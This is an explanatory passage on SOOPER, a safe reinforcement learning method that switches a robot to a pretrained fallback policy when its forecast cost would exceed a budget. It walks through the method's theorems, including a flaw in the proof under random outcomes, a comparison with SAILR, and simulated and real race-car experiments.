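The highest acceptable forecast here is about 21.5. If the robot had accumulated a cost of only 2 by this point, the limit would be 38. Behaving carefully early in the episode therefore lets the robot take more risk later, which a fixed risk threshold for each action doesn't allow.

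Ideally, the forecast would use the worst dynamics consistent with the data, but finding them takes too much computation. SOOPER instead follows the average prediction of a learned dynamics model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

$$\bar Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\Big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\Big)\right]$$

Here σ_n is the model's uncertainty in episode n and λ sets the degree of pessimism. The first action is the proposed one, and the fallback policy chooses the rest.

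### The safety theorem

Let π̄_n be the combination of learning policy, switch and fallback policy that acts in episode n. Wendl and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J_c(\bar\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for every episode } n=1,\dots,N$$

The proof works forward through an episode. At the start, following the fallback policy alone would stay within the budget. Before each action, the rule checks whether the fallback policy could take over afterwards and stay within the budget. If a proposed action fails the check, the fallback policy takes over from a state that the previous check already covered.

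This reasoning is sound if every action has only one possible result. But the theorem also allows random noise, and the argument has a gap in that case. The rule counts the cost the robot actually incurred, so if a risky action happens to incur no cost, the robot can risk the same budget again.

Suppose a robot can pass five obstacles in turn, with a 20% chance of getting stuck at each one, at a cost of 100. The fallback policy would avoid them all at no cost. Without discounting, the forecast before each pass is 20, which is under the budget of 25, so the rule allows all five. But the chance of getting stuck at one of them is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, so the expected cost of the episode is 67. The error in the proof is that it bounds the forecast at the state the robot actually reaches by the average over all the states it might have reached. Subtracting the expected cost of 20 from the budget for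 each pass, whether or not the robot gets stuck, would fix this, but the robot could then make only one pass.

The theorem also requires a very large λ:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma}$$

C̄ is an upper bound on the cost per step, d_S is the number of state variables, β_N scales the model's margins of error, and σ is the size of the noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, d_S = 4, β_N = 1 and σ = 0.1, λ is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would add about 300 to the forecast, and the fallback policy would always remain in control.

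### How the agent outgrows the fallback policy

SOOPER trains the new policy on imagined episodes inside the learned model. An imagined episode ends as soon as the policy proposes an action that would trigger a handover. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from there:

$$\tilde r(s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}\underline V_r(s_t) & \text{if }\Phi_t\ge d\\ r(s_t,a_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

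Suppose a direct route earns 10 before it triggers a handover, and the fallback policy would then earn another 6. Ignoring discounting, the agent scores 16 for this route. Training favours a detour that earns 20 without a handover, but if the detour earns only 14, the agent scores higher by taking the direct route and letting the fallback policy finish. The designer doesn't have to invent a handover penalty or use a Lagrange multiplier, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training.

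When Wendl and colleagues let imagined episodes continue past the handover, the agent still incurred high costs on a simulated race car and a cart with a pole, because its training gave it no information about which actions the switch would block. Costs fell when imagined episodes ended at the handover, and the agent used the fallback policy less and less as training went on.

### How bonuses for uncertainty widen the safe set

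At first, the best policy may actually be safe but impossible to prove safe, because the model is too uncertain about where it leads. In the worked example, suppose the forecast of 23 consists of 17 for expected cost and 6 for uncertainty. If more data halve the uncertainty term, the forecast falls to 20, and the learning policy may continue from a position where it previously had to hand control to the fallback policy.

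An agent that only pursued reward might never collect those data, since the uncertain region may look unrewarding. ActSafe deals with this by ignoring reward at first. SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward in its imagined episodes, so it can explore and work on the task at the same time:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\tilde r_t+b_1u_t+b_2u_t\big)\right]$$

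Here r̃_t is the reward at step t in the imagined episode, and u_t is the size of the model's uncertainty σ_n at that step. The weight b₁ is for learning how to earn more reward, and b₂ is for making more policies provably safe. Uncertainty therefore raises the learning policy's objective, but it also uses up the switch's budget. The agent explores unfamiliar situations as far as the budget allows, then hands control to the fallback policy.

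The second theorem limits the regret over N episodes:

$$R(N)\le O\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N\right)$$

Γ is the *maximum information gain*, a measure of how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics from that much data. If Γ grows slowly, as it does for very smooth dynamics, average regret per episode falls towards zero. If Γ grows like N^{1/7} or faster, the bound grows at least as fast as N, so it doesn't show whether the agent improves.

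Even in the favourable case, the bound describes only the long run. Its hidden constant includes the factor exp(D²/(2σ_a²)), where D is the greatest distance between two actions and σ_a is the randomness in the fallback policy's actions. For two motors with commands between −1 and 1 and σ_a = 0.1, this factor is e⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10¹⁷³. The constant also grows as the cost of switching to the fallback policy approaches the budget, much as DOPE's bound grows when the baseline's cost is close to the budget.

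### SAILR

An older method uses a similar switch but compares the proposed action with the fallback policy instead of the budget. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, propose SAILR for problems where a failure ends the episode, such as a robot falling over. Let Q̄(s, a) be the estimated chance of failure if the robot performs action a and the fallback policy μ then takes over. SAILR blocks the action if

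$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

Suppose η = 0.05. If the fallback policy would fail 1% of the time, SAILR blocks any action with a risk above 6%. If the robot is already falling and the fallback policy would fail 90% of the time, SAILR allows risks of up to 95%. A fixed threshold of 10% would block every action in that state and leave control with the fallback policy, which can hardly help.

For the agent, a blocked action ends the training episode with a reward of −1. Wagener and colleagues prove that the protected policy's chance of failure exceeds the estimate for the fallback policy by at most (σ + η)/(1 − γ), where σ here measures how far the estimate falls short of being cautious. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0, this bound is one percentage point when η is 0.0001, but 5 when η is 0.05, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

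SAILR's guarantee also covers the finished policy with the switch turned off, whereas SOOPER's requires the switch to stay on. But the SAILR agent has to learn its modified task almost perfectly. If returns can reach 100, stopping training 0.1 short of the best return can add ten percentage points to the chance of failure.

The possible loss of reward depends on how often the switch would interrupt the best policy. If the discounted probability of an interruption is 10% and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 20 out of a possible 100. Wagener and colleagues suggest using new data to improve the blocking rule, but Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR gives no conditions that guarantee these interruptions will become rare, and they offer SOOPER's regret theorem in response.

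### Tests from the same starting policy

The experiments use a neural-network version of SOOPER, which differs from the algorithm in the theorems:

| | Theorems | Neural-network version |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Margins that contain the true dynamics with high probability | Spread of an ensemble's predictions |
| Weight λ | Set by the formula | A setting for the designer to choose |
| Training in the model | Finds the best policy | A fixed number of updates |
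| Cost | Expected discounted cost | Undiscounted cost, usually averaged over 128 episodes |

Wendl and colleagues compared it with SAILR and two ordinary constrained algorithms. One, primal-dual training, adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. The other, CRPO, improves reward while the cost estimate is within the limit and reduces cost when it isn't. *CRPO* (2020) proves that the method's constraint error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many updates. Neither algorithm switches to a fallback policy or has a guarantee for the early episodes. All four methods started from the same pretrained policy and used the same kind of dynamics model.

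In five simulated tasks, the starting policy came from SPiDR and the target environment had different dynamics:

| Task | Cost | Source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching goals | Hazards and collisions with vases | Motor strength |
| Race car | Hitting obstacles or leaving the arena | Tyre forces missing from the simulator |
| Cart swinging up a pole | Cart outside its permitted range | Pole length, motor strength |
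| Two-legged walker | Joints moving too fast | Torso length, motor strength |
| Humanoid | Joints outside their permitted range | Friction, motor strength |

Over five runs per task, SOOPER's largest average cost in any iteration stayed within the budget in all five tasks. Wherever another method also stayed within the budget, SOOPER earned about as much reward as that method or more. It earned far more than the starting policy in the Point task, but improved little on that policy in the humanoid task.

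Wendl and colleagues changed the source of the starting policy in two further tests. In the first, they trained it on 2 million recorded steps from an easier Point task. SOOPER then stayed within the budget and outperformed the other three methods. In the second, the agent had to swing up the pole using only three small greyscale images at a time. It reused the image-processing layers of its pretrained policy and learned a dynamics model of their output. Of the methods tested, only SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout, and it came close to the best possible reward.

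The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, controlled at 60 decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. The starting policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget throughout and roughly doubled the starting policy's reward, while CRPO exceeded the budget.

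SOOPER also worked when the starting policy was trained on 25,000 steps from the real car, or about ten minutes of driving. The team collected these steps by running the simulator-trained policy, so the car still depended on a simulator for its first safe behaviour.

These are strong results for real hardware, but they don't show that the car never hit a tyre. A collision counts against the budget according to the car's kinetic energy, so gentle contact uses little of it. The published curves also average the five runs, which could hide a run that exceeded the budget. Even if all five stayed within the budget, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that would exceed it is 45%.

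### What the switch and the starting policy contribute

Wendl and colleagues separated protection from learning by keeping SOOPER's switch but training the new policy with CRPO. This version also stayed safe, but it learned more slowly and earned less reward by the end of training. The switch therefore provides most of the safety, while the early endings and the final reward help the agent improve.

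A fallback policy that only brakes can also keep the agent safe. In another experiment, the researchers halved the radius of the goal in the Point task, which made it harder to find. SAILR with a hand-written braking policy stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, even though both started with the same pretrained networks. With either kind of fallback, a new policy learned from scratch didn't master the task within 200 episodes. A pretrained policy thus reduces the exploration needed, as well as preventing accidents.

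### If the fallback policy is unsafe

The safety theorem assumes that the fallback policy meets the budget under every dynamics model that is plausible at the start. If the budget is 25 and the forecast for the fallback policy is already 30 at the first step, the switch hands control to the fallback policy immediately, and the cost of every episode exceeds the budget. If the fallback policy's true cost is 30 but the forecast is 20, the violation happens without warning.

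SPiDR makes the fallback policy more likely to be safe but can't guarantee it if every simulator lacks the same hazard. In one experiment, the researchers added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The starting policies had never trained with such noise. SOOPER still stayed within the budget in every task because the starting policies were cautious enough to tolerate the noise.

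The regret theorem requires a stronger condition, that from every state the fallback policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy. Suppose the best route leads through a narrow passage, where a skilled driver would incur a cost of 5 but the fallback policy would get stuck and incur 40. Even with the full budget of 25 available, the switch will prevent the learning policy from entering, however skilled that policy becomes. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that when the condition fails, SOOPER finds only the best policy among those from which the fallback policy can always take over safely. A more cautious starting policy is fine as long as it can cope with unusual positions. In the Point task, SOOPER reached the same performance from three starting policies with different degrees of caution.

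### If the model is confidently wrong

Both theorems assume *calibrated* uncertainty, meaning that the true dynamics lie within the model's margins of error with high probability. They also assume that the designer knows how complex the dynamics are and how abruptly they can change. The neural networks' uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be calibrated, although Wendl and colleagues found them reliable in practice.

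In the worked example, the learning policy stays in control when the forecast is 20. If all the networks share the same error and the true future cost is 60, the episode ends with a total of 12 + 0.605 × 60 ≈ 48, almost twice the budget. The switch would also let the agent open valve 3 if all the networks predicted that nothing would happen.

Raising λ helps only where the networks disagree at least a little. In the pole task, higher values kept the cost within the budget more consistently but yielded less reward. Finding the lowest safe value on a real system would mean trying some that are too low to be safe.

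### If an average limit is not enough

The budget limits expected cost, so even a sound guarantee would allow an occasional disaster. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of entering particular states to future work.

Discounting weakens the protection further in long episodes. Suppose again that the accumulated cost is 12 and that each unsafe step costs 1, so the forecast is at most 100 before the uncertainty penalty is added. From step 204 onwards, even a forecast of 100 adds less than 13 to the total after discounting. The robot could spend the remaining 796 steps of a 1,000-step episode in hazards without triggering the switch, and the discounted cost would still be within the budget. A designer who cares equally about every step needs a discount factor much closer to 1, which makes the λ in the theorem larger.

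### If nobody can reset the robot

Each episode starts in a new state with a full budget, and the fallback policy only has to be safe from that state. A robot that works continuously is not reset this way, so once it hands over control, the fallback policy stays in control indefinitely unless someone decides when the learning policy may resume.

Returning control to the learner each time the robot reaches a safe resting place would let learning resume, but it would also reset the cost budget. With a limit of 25 between rests, a robot that did this 50 times a day could incur an expected cost of 50 × 25 = 1,250 a day without exceeding the limit. If the robot breaks or gets stuck, it has no next episode in which to use what it learned. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single continuous run as an open problem.
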